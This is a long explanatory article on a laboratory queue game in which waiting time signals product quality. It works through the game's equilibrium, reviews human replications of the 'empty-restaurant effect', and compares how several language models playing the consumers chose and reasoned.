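# When a language model's reasoning compares payoffs and misses what the situation reveals

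## What is the purchase decision, and what is a signal?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now use these models to make or simulate decisions, including purchases. A model often writes out a short calculation before it chooses. In one game, each buyer starts with 4.00 and can buy a product that is equally likely to be worth 3.50 or nothing, but loses 1.00 for each week of waiting for delivery. With a one-week wait, buying yields 4.00 − 1.00 + 1.75 = 4.75 on average. Not buying yields 4.00, so the model buys. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, report this comparison from the reasoning of Llama-70B, which Meta developed and lets anyone download.

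The arithmetic is right, but whether it settles the decision depends on what the other buyers know, which the calculation leaves out. The wait is one week because nobody has ordered yet. If none of the other buyers knows anything about the product's value, the lack of orders is no evidence about it, and the calculation is complete. If some of them do know, they may have declined to order because the product is worthless. The figure of 1.75 is then in doubt, because it is based on a 50% chance of high value that the short wait should have lowered.

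People often draw this kind of conclusion from queues. In 1947 William Luksenburg, a Holocaust survivor, joined a long line outside an unmarked building in Berlin because so many people seemed willing to wait in it. Half an hour later he learned that it led to visas for America. *Why Long Lines Can be Good for Shoppers, and Business*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, tells this story and also describes tourists who avoid empty restaurants in an unfamiliar city. Presumably the tourists suppose that some diners are locals who know where the food is bad. How reliable such a conclusion is depends on what the people in the line know. When the iPhone 3G went on sale in 2008, staff of the mobile operator Orange joined the customers outside its shops, though the company denied that they were posing as customers. A passer-by would have learned more from that line about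 Orange's marketing than about the phone.

### The rules of the queue game

Kremer and Debo built a laboratory game around this inference in *Inferring Quality from Wait Time* (2016). Davis, Flicker and colleagues repeated the game with students at the University of South Carolina and the University of Michigan in *Replication Report for "Inferring Quality from Wait Time"* (2023). Zhang and colleagues then turned the instructions into prompts and had language models play all the consumers.

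Four consumers form a market, and a firm offers them 26 products one after another. For each product a random draw sets the value at 3.50 or 0, with equal chances, and the consumers arrive in a random order. Each of them decides once, on arrival, whether to order. The firm delivers one unit a week, so the wait it quotes equals the number of earlier buyers plus one: a single week if nobody has ordered, four weeks if all three of the others have. Every week of waiting costs 1.00. A consumer who does not order keeps the endowment of 4.00, and a consumer who orders ends up with

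4.00 − (1.00 × weeks of waiting) + value of the product.

Consumers don't know their place in the order. A consumer quoted a one-week wait may be the first to arrive, with no one to learn from, or the fourth, after three people who all declined. If consumers could see their place, the first would know to ignore the wait and the fourth to take it very seriously.

Each consumer also has a fixed chance of being informed, which means seeing the product's true value before deciding. This chance is 0% in the *no-informed condition* and 50% in the *half-informed condition* (q00 and q50 in the papers), and everyone knows it. An uninformed consumer in the half-informed condition therefore knows that each person ahead had a 50% chance of seeing the true value, but cannot tell who did.

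Kremer and Debo also ran a version with only 5% informed consumers, and others in which a high value was less likely from the start. The replication and the model study used only the two conditions above. Zhang and colleagues used the models to simulate 32 subjects without informed consumers and 68 with them, matching the original human sample sizes.

Because the firm always delivers one unit a week, a consumer can convert the wait exactly into a number of earlier buyers. This is a simplification, since real queues are harder to interpret. In the mathematical model of *Signaling Quality via Queues*, the firm chooses between a fast and a slow rate of service, so a long queue might come from a good product or from a slow firm. Uninformed consumers in that model still revise their belief about quality when they see the queue, but they also have to consider how fast the firm is working.

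### Expected value and the payoff-only rule

The *expected value* of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Ordering at a one-week wait leaves the consumer with 6.50 if the product is good and 3.00 if it is worthless, so at even odds its expected value is 4.75. The *payoff-only rule* is to choose the option with the higher expected value, using only the probabilities stated in the task. Here the stated probability is 50%, so in both conditions a consumer following the rule orders at a one-week wait and refuses at any longer wait.

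Not ordering pays 4.00 in every row of this table.

| Wait | Average payoff from ordering, at a 50% chance of high value | Payoff if the value is 3.50 | Payoff if the value is 0 | Ordering pays on average if the chance of high value exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.75 | 6.50 | 3.00 | 29% |
| 2 weeks | 3.75 | 5.50 | 2.00 | 57% |
| 3 weeks | 2.75 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 4 weeks | 1.75 | 3.50 | 0.00 | never |

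Informed consumers know whether the product is good, so they don't need to average over the possibilities. They should order a good product if the wait is three weeks or less, and never order a worthless one. Their decisions therefore depend on the hidden value, and the wait that later consumers see depends on those decisions.

That makes the wait a *signal*, an observable feature of the situation that should change the probability given to something unobserved. The probability before taking the signal into account is the *prior*, here 50%, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. According to Kremer and Debo, when there are informed consumers in the market, low-quality products tend to produce shorter waits and high-quality products longer ones, so a short wait should lower an uninformed consumer's estimate of quality and a long one may raise it. Calculating the size of the change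 requires Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

In the no-informed condition, the wait is not a signal of value, because none of the earlier consumers could see the value when they ordered. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and the payoff-only rule does as well as a rule that also considers the wait.

An incomplete calculation can still lead to the right choice, as the last column of the table shows. At a one-week wait, ordering costs 1.00 for a chance at 3.50, so it pays on average if that chance is above 1.00/3.50, or about 29%. Refusing would be better only if the short wait lowered the probability from 50% to below 29%. At two weeks the margin is much smaller, since a rise from 50% to 58% would be enough to make ordering worthwhile. A model that ignores the signal and orders at one week may therefore be right, and its choice alone doesn't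 show which calculation it made. This is a large part of the reason for examining the written reasoning as well.

The reasoning also needs careful reading, because the wait matters in two ways in the half-informed condition. It costs 1.00 a week, and it is evidence about the product. A model that writes "4.00 − 1.00 + 1.75" counts the wait only as a cost, but a reader could easily credit the model with having used the queue as evidence.

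Even without a signal, someone might depart from the payoff-only rule because expected value ignores their attitude to risk. A person who refuses to buy at a one-week wait in the no-informed condition may prefer a certain 4.00 to an even gamble between 6.50 and 3.00, which is not a mistake about probabilities. Comparing the same wait across the two conditions removes much of this difficulty, because the possible payoffs are identical and only the other consumers' knowledge differs. If people buy less at a one-week wait when others may be informed, general caution about gambles is a poor explanation.

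### Prompted reasoning and reasoning models

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, such as "4.75 is more than 4.00, so order". A *reasoning trace* is the chain of thought written for one decision. Models write this text for two reasons, and which reason applies affects what an experiment can show.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the person running the model asks it to explain its reasoning. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues added the sentence "Explain your reasoning process first" to their existing prompt. The sentence does not suggest a method or mention the queue or the other consumers. They also tried a structured version, which divides the reasoning into stages suited to the task, such as a cost-benefit analysis.

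A *reasoning model*, by contrast, has been trained to reason at length before answering, without being told to, typically by practicing on many problems with rewards for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues make much the same distinction. They describe built-in reasoning as coming from a model's later training or from the way it runs, with some of the steps possibly hidden from the user. Their experiments used ordinary models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, none of them current by late 2026, and measured the effect of adding an instruction to reason. Even if that instruction made choices worse, training a model to reason might not. An ordinary model told to explain itself may produce the first calculation that fits the format, while a reasoning model's training has given at least some reward for checking whether the calculation was the right one. Experiments would need to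 test whether it does check.

Zhang and colleagues thought that instructing a model to reason more explicitly might bring its choices closer to people's, or might push them towards an optimal rule that people do not follow. They counted the second outcome as a failure, although someone who wanted a good purchase would count it as a success.

### Matching people and choosing well

The disagreement arises because researchers have models make simulated purchases for two purposes. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes these as separate lines of research, one on whether models can imitate humans and one on what happens when humans delegate decisions to models.

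Zhang and colleagues belong to the first. Laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, and a model that behaved like the participants would let researchers try out a theory before recruiting anyone. A model succeeds at this job when its choices match people's, including their mistakes. In a loose match, the model shows the same effect as people, such as buying less in one condition than in another. In a stricter match, the whole distribution of responses is similar. Zhang and colleagues test for the stricter match with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. For a choice between ordering and refusing, it equals the gap between the two purchase rates. Oddly, their prompts tell the model to maximise profit, but their analysis scores it on how closely it resembles people. They did this because any hint about how people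 usually behave would have put the answer in the prompt.

Matching people's behavior is also hard outside the laboratory. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations with recorded outcomes. The simulated versions of customers who bought nothing resisted only half as much as the real customers, so a simulator can sound like a customer without making the same decisions.

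The other purpose is to buy things for somebody. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party decides for another with imperfect information and perhaps different aims. The model never observes what its user really wants, so it works from a prompt, past purchases and any other data it has. Researchers test such shopping agents in simulated stores. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), for instance, varies prices, ratings and psychological nudges on a realistic shopping site and records what the agent picks.

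Delegating purchases to AI is still rare. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend, but using AI to look for a present doesn't mean letting it pay. According to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents over the weekend. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total during the same period a year earlier, so the agents' share was around 0.05%.

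An agent that copies its user's mistakes is not very useful, so the standard here is choosing well. This means picking the option that serves the user best given everything the situation reveals. In the queue game, if the user cares only about the average payoff, that is the option with the higher expected value *at the posterior*. The payoff-only rule always meets this standard when no consumers are informed, but it may not when half of them are.

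The same behaviour can score well under one standard and badly under the other. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gives models the behavioural traits of real individuals to bring their decisions closer to human ones, while *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gives higher scores to models that are less prone to bias. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) sorts answers into three groups: rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) and other. It also separates questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. In the queue game, disliking a gamble is a preference, but it is a mistaken belief that a product nobody has ordered is still 50% likely to be good when some of those who passed it up may have known its value. That belief is wrong whatever the user's taste for risk.

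Sorting answers into rational and human-like works best where people reliably make mistakes. It is harder in the queue game, because the theory recommends revising one's estimate after seeing the wait, and people might well do that unprompted. They might also revise too much. Suppose the posterior at a one-week wait is still above 29%, but a third of people refuse to order. A model that orders every time then chooses well but matches people badly, and it may have chosen well without considering the other consumers at all. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cautions that agreement between human and model choices does not, on its own, establish that the same mechanism produced them.

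## What does the waiting time tell a buyer?

With no informed consumers, the payoff-only rule of ordering at one week and refusing at any longer wait solves the game. Once half the consumers may be informed, the even odds that rule assumes no longer hold. How far the odds shift depends on what the other consumers do at each wait, and their choices depend on what they infer from the waits they see. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which everybody is responding as well as possible to everybody else.

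### Counting the ways to see each wait

The solution below is an original calculation from the published rules. It assumes that consumers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff, and that they respond optimally to one another. As before, informed consumers order only good products, at waits of up to three weeks, and nobody should order at four weeks. The choices still to be worked out are those of uninformed consumers at waits of one, two and three weeks.

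Suppose they order when the wait is one week, refuse when it is two and order when it is three. We can test this guess by following the line as it builds and checking whether any of them would rather do something else.

If the product is good, the first consumer sees a one-week wait and orders, informed or not. The second consumer therefore always sees two weeks. At two weeks, an informed consumer orders and an uninformed one refuses, so the line grows with probability 1/2, and the third consumer is equally likely to see two weeks or three. Everybody orders at three weeks, so the fourth consumer sees four weeks half the time, three weeks a quarter of the time, and two weeks a quarter of the time.

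If the product is worthless, only uninformed consumers order it, and only when the wait is one week. The first uninformed consumer to arrive raises the wait to two weeks. Nobody orders after that, so the wait can't reach three weeks.

| Place in the order | Good: 1 week | Good: 2 weeks | Good: 3 weeks | Good: 4 weeks | Worthless: 1 week | Worthless: 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
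| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Third | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Total | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.875 | 2.125 |

Consumers don't know their place and are equally likely to have any of the four, so the totals are what matter to them. Good and worthless products are equally common to begin with, and Bayes' rule reduces to

chance of high value at a given wait = total if good ÷ (total if good + total if worthless).

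This gives 1 ÷ 2.875, or 0.348, at one week; 1.75 ÷ 3.875, or 0.452, at two weeks; and exactly 1 at three and four weeks.

| Wait | Chance of high value | Average payoff from ordering | Best choice | Payoff-only calculation | Payoff-only choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.348 | 4.22 | order | 4.75 | order |
| 2 weeks | 0.452 | 3.58 | refuse | 3.75 | refuse |
| 3 weeks | 1 | 4.50 | order | 2.75 | refuse |
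| 4 weeks | 1 | 3.50 | refuse | 1.75 | refuse |

When the product is good, the first consumer always orders, so only that consumer can see a one-week wait. Anyone who sees one week therefore either came first and has learned nothing, or came later, which means the product is worthless. The chance of having come first is 2 ÷ 2.875, about 70%, and the chance that the product is good is half of that, 0.348.

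A two-week wait is mixed evidence about the product. Somebody has ordered, which is more likely if the product is good. But the wait may have stayed at two weeks because later consumers didn't order, and an informed consumer would have ordered if the product were good. A consumer who knew they were second to choose would put the chance of high value at 2/3 and should order, for an average of 4.33. A consumer who knew they were fourth would put the chance at 0.22. A consumer who doesn't know their position should refuse. A three-week wait shows that the product is good, because somebody must have ordered at two weeks, and only an informed consumer does that, and only when the product is good.

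Three checks support the arithmetic. The totals add up to four for both a good product and a worthless one, because each of the four consumers sees exactly one wait. The four posteriors, weighted by how often each wait occurs, average to the prior of 50%. The best choices in the second table match the guess used to calculate them, so no uninformed consumer would gain by choosing differently.

There is also no second equilibrium if consumers are risk-neutral. At a one-week wait, the chance of high value is 31.9% if none of the other uninformed consumers order and 34.8% if all of them do. Both figures are above the 29% needed, so an uninformed consumer should order whatever the others do. Given that everyone orders at one week, the chance of high value at two weeks is between 42.1% and 45.2% whatever the uninformed do there, well below the 57% needed. Uninformed consumers therefore all refuse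 at two weeks, which is why a three-week wait proves that the product is good.

### What the payoff-only rule gets wrong

When the wait is one week, the payoff-only rule leads to the right action, which is to order, but it gives ordering an advantage of 0.75 over refusing when the true advantage is 0.22. At three weeks the rule leads to the wrong action, because it gives an order a value of 2.75 when the order is certain to be worth 4.50.

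This mistake lowers an uninformed consumer's earnings by only about 0.05 per decision, because the consumer sees a three-week wait in about 9% of decisions and loses 0.50 by refusing it. An experimenter who looked only at earnings would have trouble telling a consumer who understood the queue from one who ignored it. Even if every uninformed consumer in the market followed the payoff-only rule, a three-week wait would still prove high value, because only informed consumers order at two weeks, but the uninformed consumers would all refuse the three-week wait anyway.

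The proof fails if the other uninformed consumers behave differently. Suppose they order at one or two weeks and refuse at three. A worthless product can then reach a three-week wait because uninformed consumers ordered it. The totals at three weeks become 1.5 for a good product and 0.75 for a worthless one, so the chance of high value falls to 2/3. Ordering is then worth 1.00 + 3.50 × 2/3 = 3.33, and refusing is right. If the uninformed consumers also order at three weeks, the chance falls further, to about 0.62.

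If uninformed consumers always order at one week and at three, only about 19% of them need to order at two weeks as well before ordering at three stops being worthwhile. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) compares language models with people in this game and reports that human purchase rates fall as the wait grows but stay above zero in both conditions. A refusal at three weeks therefore doesn't show whether a participant ignored the signal or correctly judged that the people ahead were not reliable enough.

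Buyers in ordinary queues can also go wrong by misjudging the people in line. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes research on customers who differ in patience. Impatient customers who know nothing about a service wait for others to join, hoping to learn from informed people, but those who join may be just as uninformed and only more patient. Impatient customers who assume others are as impatient as they are also overestimate the quality behind a long queue. This makes sense, because a long queue of people who hate waiting would be strong evidence of quality.

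### What people did at a short wait

Kremer and Debo ran the original experiment with 100 students at Pennsylvania State University, in groups of four. Eight groups had no informed consumers, and 17 did. The replication used 100 students in South Carolina and 104 in Michigan. In all three samples, uninformed consumers ordered less at a one-week wait when others might be informed. This is the *empty-restaurant effect*, in which people buy less at a short wait because the lack of earlier buyers suggests low quality.

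| Sample | Groups, no-informed / half-informed | Ordering at one week, no-informed | Ordering at one week, half-informed | Interaction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Pennsylvania | 8 / 17 | 95% | 68% | 0.85 |
| Replication, South Carolina | 12 / 13 | 95% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Replication, Michigan | 13 / 13 | 94% | 68% | 0.69 |

The percentages are estimates from a regression that allows for differences between groups, because the four members of a group are not independent observations. One person's order changes the wait the next person sees. In every sample, the gap between conditions is far too large to be due to chance. The drop in Michigan matches the original almost exactly, while the drop in South Carolina is a little over half as large. The replication project's page for *Inferring Quality from Wait Time* records a full replication.

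For the last column, Davis and colleagues fitted a probit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the chance of ordering depends on the wait, the condition and the two combined. The coefficient on the combination measures how much less each extra week of waiting puts people off when half the consumers may be informed. It should be positive if people treat a long wait partly as good news. It was positive and statistically significant at every site, though only modestly so in South Carolina (p = 0.021).

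Davis and colleagues chose this new regression in consultation with Kremer and Debo, who had originally tested jointly whether ordering differed between the conditions at any of the four waits, and found that it did. Davis and colleagues thought that test was too weak for a replication, because any difference would pass, even one in the opposite direction.

The positive coefficient is still weaker evidence about long waits than it looks. The regression fits a single slope to each condition, and the half-informed condition starts from a much lower ordering rate at one week. If people in the two conditions ordered equally often at two, three and four weeks, the slope would still be flatter in the half-informed condition and the coefficient would still be positive, even if nobody treated a long wait as good news. Kremer and Debo give more direct evidence in *Inferring Quality from Wait Time*.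 They report that purchasing "might even increase in the wait time", which could not happen if waiting were only a drawback.

The short-wait result is solid, but it fits poorly with the game's solution. Risk-neutral consumers who reasoned perfectly would always order when the wait is one week, in both conditions. People clearly inferred something from the wait that the payoff-only rule leaves out, and this led many of them to refuse a bet that was still slightly in their favour.

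### Why people refuse a bet that is still favourable

One answer is that people choose somewhat randomly, and make more mistakes when a mistake loses them less. Someone who refuses at one week gives up 0.75 on average when no consumers are informed, but only 0.22 when half are. In the second case, a moment's inattention or a vague feeling about empty shops can determine the choice.

Economists often describe this with a logit rule, in which the chance of ordering rises smoothly with the gain from ordering:

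chance of ordering = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × gain)).

The number *k* measures how sensitive people are to the gain. If *k* is zero, they are equally likely to choose either option, and if it is very large, they always take the better one. For 95% of consumers to order at a gain of 0.75, *k* must be about 3.9. With that value, 70% of consumers order under the rule when the gain is 0.22.

That figure still assumes that the other consumers choose perfectly. If all consumers, including the informed ones, follow the same noisy rule and know that the others do, the gain at one week shrinks a little further and the predicted rate is about 66%. The actual rate was 68% in both the original sample and the Michigan sample. South Carolina's rate of 80% is well above the prediction, so the students there either inferred less from the short wait or chose more carefully.

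The same calculation gives a purchase rate of about 27% at two weeks in both conditions. At three weeks, the rate is under 1% without informed consumers and about 50% with them. With informed consumers, ordering at three weeks roughly breaks even despite the stray orders at two weeks, because fewer uninformed consumers order at one week and a worthless product is less likely to get its first orders. Noisy choice can therefore produce both the drop in purchases at short waits and the rise between two and three weeks.

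In a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone chooses noisily and allows for the noise in others' choices. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995, and *Inferring Quality from Wait Time* cites their paper, along with later work on noisy choice in cascades and in operations. Kremer and Debo's theory predicts that consumers may walk away despite a short wait. Perfectly optimal, risk-neutral consumers would never do this with the payoffs in this version of the game, so a theory that predicts the effect here must include noise or some other departure from that ideal.

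A good fit is limited evidence. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium in its general form can account for any pattern of behaviour in any standard one-shot game, unless one adds assumptions about the noise. The logit rule with one fixed *k* adds such assumptions, so it could have failed. But coming close at one wait, in two samples out of three, is only a modest success.

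Caution is another possible explanation, but only if the consumer also revises the odds. Moderate caution is commonly modelled by valuing each payoff by its logarithm. A consumer who does this accepts the gamble between 6.50 and 3.00 at even odds, but prefers the certain 4.00 at odds of 0.348.

When only 5% of people in Kremer and Debo's experiment knew the product's value, the others bought as if 35% did, according to Chicago Booth. With 5% informed, an empty line should hardly worry anyone. If uninformed consumers all order at one week, the chance of high value at that wait is 0.487 and ordering is worth 4.71, almost the same as with nobody informed. The noisy rule would lower purchases by only about one percentage point. With 35% informed, the chance would be 0.398 and ordering would be worth 4.39. Neither noise nor caution easily explains the participants' behavior, so they seem to have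 read far too much into the empty line, at least when few people were informed.

### Where the idea comes from

The restaurant in the effect's name has a long history in economics. In 1991 Gary Becker described two seafood restaurants across the street from each other in Palo Alto, with similar prices and quality. One had queues at busy hours, while the other had many empty seats. Becker proposed that people enjoy a meal more when the restaurant is popular, perhaps because they don't like being out of step with others, so the crowd is part of what they pay for.

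A year later Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, explained crowds by what people learn from each other. Suppose diners choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and each has a private hint that is right two times out of three. The first two diners both pick A. The third has a hint in favour of B, but the two earlier choices suggest two hints in favour of A, so the third sensibly picks A. The third diner would have picked A with either hint, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. This is an *informational cascade*, in which people keep making the same choice whatever they privately believe, and the crowd grows without adding any evidence. If the first two hints were wrong, everybody eats at the worse restaurant.

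Earlier work on queues had mostly treated them as a drawback. *Signaling Quality via Queues* traces its background to Naor's 1969 article on using tolls to limit queue length, Hassin's 1986 article on queues and uncertain product quality, and the two papers on herding. Combining these lines of work raised a difficulty, because someone who walks up to a queue sees only the people still in it, whereas the diners above could see every earlier choice in order.

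Veeraraghavan and Debo (2009) model this limited view in *Joining Longer Queues*. Customers with imperfect private hints choose between two queues without knowing their own place in the order of arrival or who came before. They don't mind waiting, so only what they infer from a queue can attract them or put them off. When customers know that the two providers serve equally fast, they can rationally ignore their own hints and join the longer queue, even if it is longer by only one person. One provider then thrives while the other stands idle, and which one thrives depends on the hint of whoever arrives when both are empty. The more people join in this way, the less a customer can learn from a long line. In the queue game, the orders that uninformed consumers place at two weeks also make a long wait less informative.

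Veeraraghavan and Debo also considered providers whose speed is unknown, which makes a long queue harder to interpret. If better service tends to be slower, a long queue is a good sign because it suggests both popularity and careful work. But a long queue may only mean a slow provider if better service tends to be faster, and customers might then do better to join the shorter queue.

The same researchers then added a cost of waiting in *Herding in Queues with Waiting Costs* (Veeraraghavan and Debo, 2011). Some customers know which of two providers is better, and the rest have only a hint. The less-informed customers want a short wait but suspect that people chose the longer line because they knew it led to the better provider. They sometimes avoid an empty queue and accept a longer wait, so the empty-restaurant effect can be a rational choice. The result depends on customers' goals. Those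 who want to limit their worst possible regret always join the shorter queue and don't use the length of the line as evidence of quality.

The solved game most closely resembles the model in *Signaling Quality via Queues*, in which a buyer faces a single queue and decides whether to join. Uninformed buyers in that model follow a strategy with a "hole": they join when the queue is shorter or longer than a certain length, but not at that length itself. In the four-person game, the hole is at two weeks. Only someone who knows the product is good will join at two weeks, so a three-week wait means that such a buyer has joined. An uninformed buyer can therefore reasonably refuse to wait two weeks but agree to wait three.

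A short queue can also be good news. Cripps and Thomas (2014), in *Strategic Experimentation in Queues*, give the example of someone looking for a taxi in an unfamiliar place. A short line could mean that taxis come often, or that local people know none will come and have gone elsewhere. In their model, people are unsure whether anyone is being served at all, and they can give up after joining. If service, when it exists, handles people faster than they arrive, queues tend to empty, and a newcomer who finds a short one should become more hopeful. But once a queue has emptied, the people who saw the service working have left, so the next arrival has to start learning from scratch.

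## What did the simulated buyers do, and what did their reasoning say?

Zhang and colleagues gave the queue game to 11 language models: DeepSeek, three GPT models from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. Davis and colleagues had confirmed in people that the empty-restaurant effect occurs at a one-week wait, and that each further week of waiting puts people off less when some consumers may be informed. None of the models reproduced both findings, and DeepSeek reproduced neither.

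These results come from the paper's 2026 revision, which differs in places from the October 2025 version. Several models' purchase rates changed drastically when other consumers might be informed, but mostly at wait times where people's rates did not. Some of the changes that least resembled human behaviour were closest to the right answer.

### How the simulation worked

Each market consisted of four copies of the same model. The no-informed condition had 32 simulated subjects in eight groups, and the half-informed condition had 68 in 17 groups. Every subject saw 26 products, for a total of 832 decisions in the no-informed condition and 1,768 in the half-informed condition. Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to answer 1 to order a product or 0 to refuse it, and used none of the models' reasoning modes.

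When one copy of a model placed an order, the wait quoted to the next copy grew longer, so a model's mistakes became part of the evidence that later copies had to interpret. This makes the results harder to judge than answers to a fixed set of questions, because the best choice at a given wait can differ from one model's market to another's.

Zhang and colleagues also set a strict standard for a successful replication. The effect had to be in the right direction and significant at the 1% level, whereas the human replication had used 5%. The students in South Carolina would have failed by this standard too, because their result for the effect of further weeks was significant only at the 5% level. So a model that failed on that finding may have behaved as much like humans as those students did. But most of the differences described below are so large that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

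### Informed buyers who got it wrong

Informed consumers have the easiest decision in the game because they know the value and only have to compare two payoffs. Three of the small models could not do this reliably. Their informed consumers chose correctly in 39%, 69% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice.

The errors also affect uninformed consumers, who can learn from the queue only if informed consumers order good products and refuse bad ones. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that informed consumers err equally often with good and worthless products and at every wait, and that uninformed consumers always order at one week. If informed consumers are perfectly accurate, the chance of high value at a one-week wait is 35%. At 70% accuracy it is 44%, so the short wait is much weaker evidence of low value. At 39% accuracy, informed consumers buy worthless products more often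 than good ones, so the short wait raises the chance of high value to 54%, slightly above the prior.

A long wait also becomes weaker evidence of quality. In the solved game, a three-week wait proves that the product is good. If the informed consumers are right only 70% of the time and the uninformed ones refuse at both two and three weeks, the chance of high value at three weeks is about 71%. Ordering is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 86%, so a consumer who understood the situation would refuse.

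The wait in these three markets carried almost no information, so even if the uninformed consumers ignored it, we learn little about whether a small model can draw inferences from a queue. A fairer test would put the small model in the uninformed role and have a computer program play the informed consumers correctly.

The same small models also failed at basic steps in a contract experiment that Zhang and colleagues simulated. One copy of a model played a manufacturer and another played a retailer, who could accept or reject the manufacturer's terms. Qwen-7B rejected every contract, so both sides earned nothing, and Llama-3B accepted 5% of contracts under one wording and 3% under another. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Some of the models just played their part badly, so there is no need to explain these results by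 subtle strategic reasoning.

### What uninformed buyers did at each wait

The larger models are more informative. This table shows the wait at which each of four models changed most between the conditions. The last column gives the best choice in the half-informed condition when all the other consumers choose optimally, with the average payoff from ordering in brackets. The payoff from refusing is always 4.00.

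| Model | Wait | Ordering, no-informed | Ordering, half-informed | Best choice, half-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 week | 100% | 11.7% | order (4.22) |
| Llama-70B | 2 weeks | 18.6% | 88.5% | refuse (3.58) |
| DeepSeek | 3 weeks | 0.7% | 89.1% | order (4.50) |
| Qwen-32B | 3 weeks | 1.0% | 51.4% | order (4.50) |

GPT-4 is the only one of the four with a clear empty-restaurant effect. But its purchases at a one-week wait fell by 88 percentage points, compared with 15 to 27 for people. It also did not buy at longer waits, whether or not anyone was informed. If it had refused at one week because the lack of orders suggested low quality, a queue should have made it at least somewhat more willing to buy. It seems more likely that the mention of better-informed consumers made it cautious in general.

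A related model provides some evidence for this reading. Kong and colleagues also ran the game on GPT-4o, and in one version their prompt described both conditions of the experiment. GPT-4o then ordered less at one week when others might be informed. Its reasoning attributed this to being uninformed and becoming more averse to risk, and did not mention that informed people might have passed the product up. By the hypothesis test, this is a successful replication of the empty-restaurant effect, although the model had not drawn the inference that gives the effect its name.

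DeepSeek and Qwen-32B did the opposite of GPT-4. They almost always ordered at one week in both conditions, but at three weeks they ordered far more often when others might be informed than in the other condition. This difference is hard to explain unless they were responding to the queue. A three-week wait lowers the payoff by the same amount in both conditions, and at even odds ordering is worth only 2.75. General caution would lower purchases, and a general liking for products that experts might buy should have raised them at every wait.

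The October 2025 version of the paper concluded that the models reacted to the presence of informed consumers but did not raise their estimate of quality as people do. The three-week figures for DeepSeek and Qwen-32B don't fit that conclusion, because both models, at least in their choices, treated a long queue as a sign of higher quality, DeepSeek very strongly.

It is also unclear why DeepSeek failed the test on further weeks of waiting. As the wait rose from one week to three, its purchase rate fell from nearly 100% to under 1% without informed consumers, but only to 89.1% with them. That looks like a much flatter decline, as in the human finding. DeepSeek may have failed because of its purchases at two and four weeks, or because of how the test handles rates so close to 0% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues replaced the regressions from the human replication with simpler comparisons of purchase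 rates, because the original variables overlapped too much to separate their effects.

Llama-70B is the odd case. With informed consumers in the market, it ordered nearly nine times out of ten when the wait was two weeks, but stopped ordering when it was three. So it was more likely to order after one person had bought the product, but not after two had. It may have treated the single order as a recommendation strong enough to outweigh a cost of 2.00 but not 3.00. That would be right for someone who knew they were second in line, but it leaves out that other consumers may have seen the same two-week wait and walked away.

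### Overall purchase rates

Zhang and colleagues also report a Wasserstein distance for each model in each condition. Here, this distance is the gap between the model's overall purchase rate and people's, with all the waits pooled.

| Model | Distance, no-informed | Distance, half-informed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3B | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama-70B | 0.19 | 0.04 |
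| Qwen-7B | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.30 | 0.04 |

In the no-informed condition, GPT-4 ordered whenever the wait was one week and never when it was longer, so every product got one order from its four consumers, a rate of 25%. People's rate differed from this by 0.30, and since a rate can't be negative, it must have been about 55%, or more than two orders per product. People must therefore have ordered often at two weeks and sometimes at three, although both lose money on average when nobody is informed. The noisy-choice rule fitted earlier to the one-week purchases would produce an overall rate of only about 40%, so it understates how willing people were to wait.

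In this condition, GPT-4 made the best possible choice every time, but its choices were still quite unlike people's. Qwen-7B's were within 0.01 of people's. But when half the consumers could be informed, Qwen-7B was further from people than any model except Llama-3B, which suggests that its close match in the simpler condition was luck. Qwen-14B's distance of 0.55 implies that it ordered almost nothing even at a one-week wait, where an order gains 0.75 on average.

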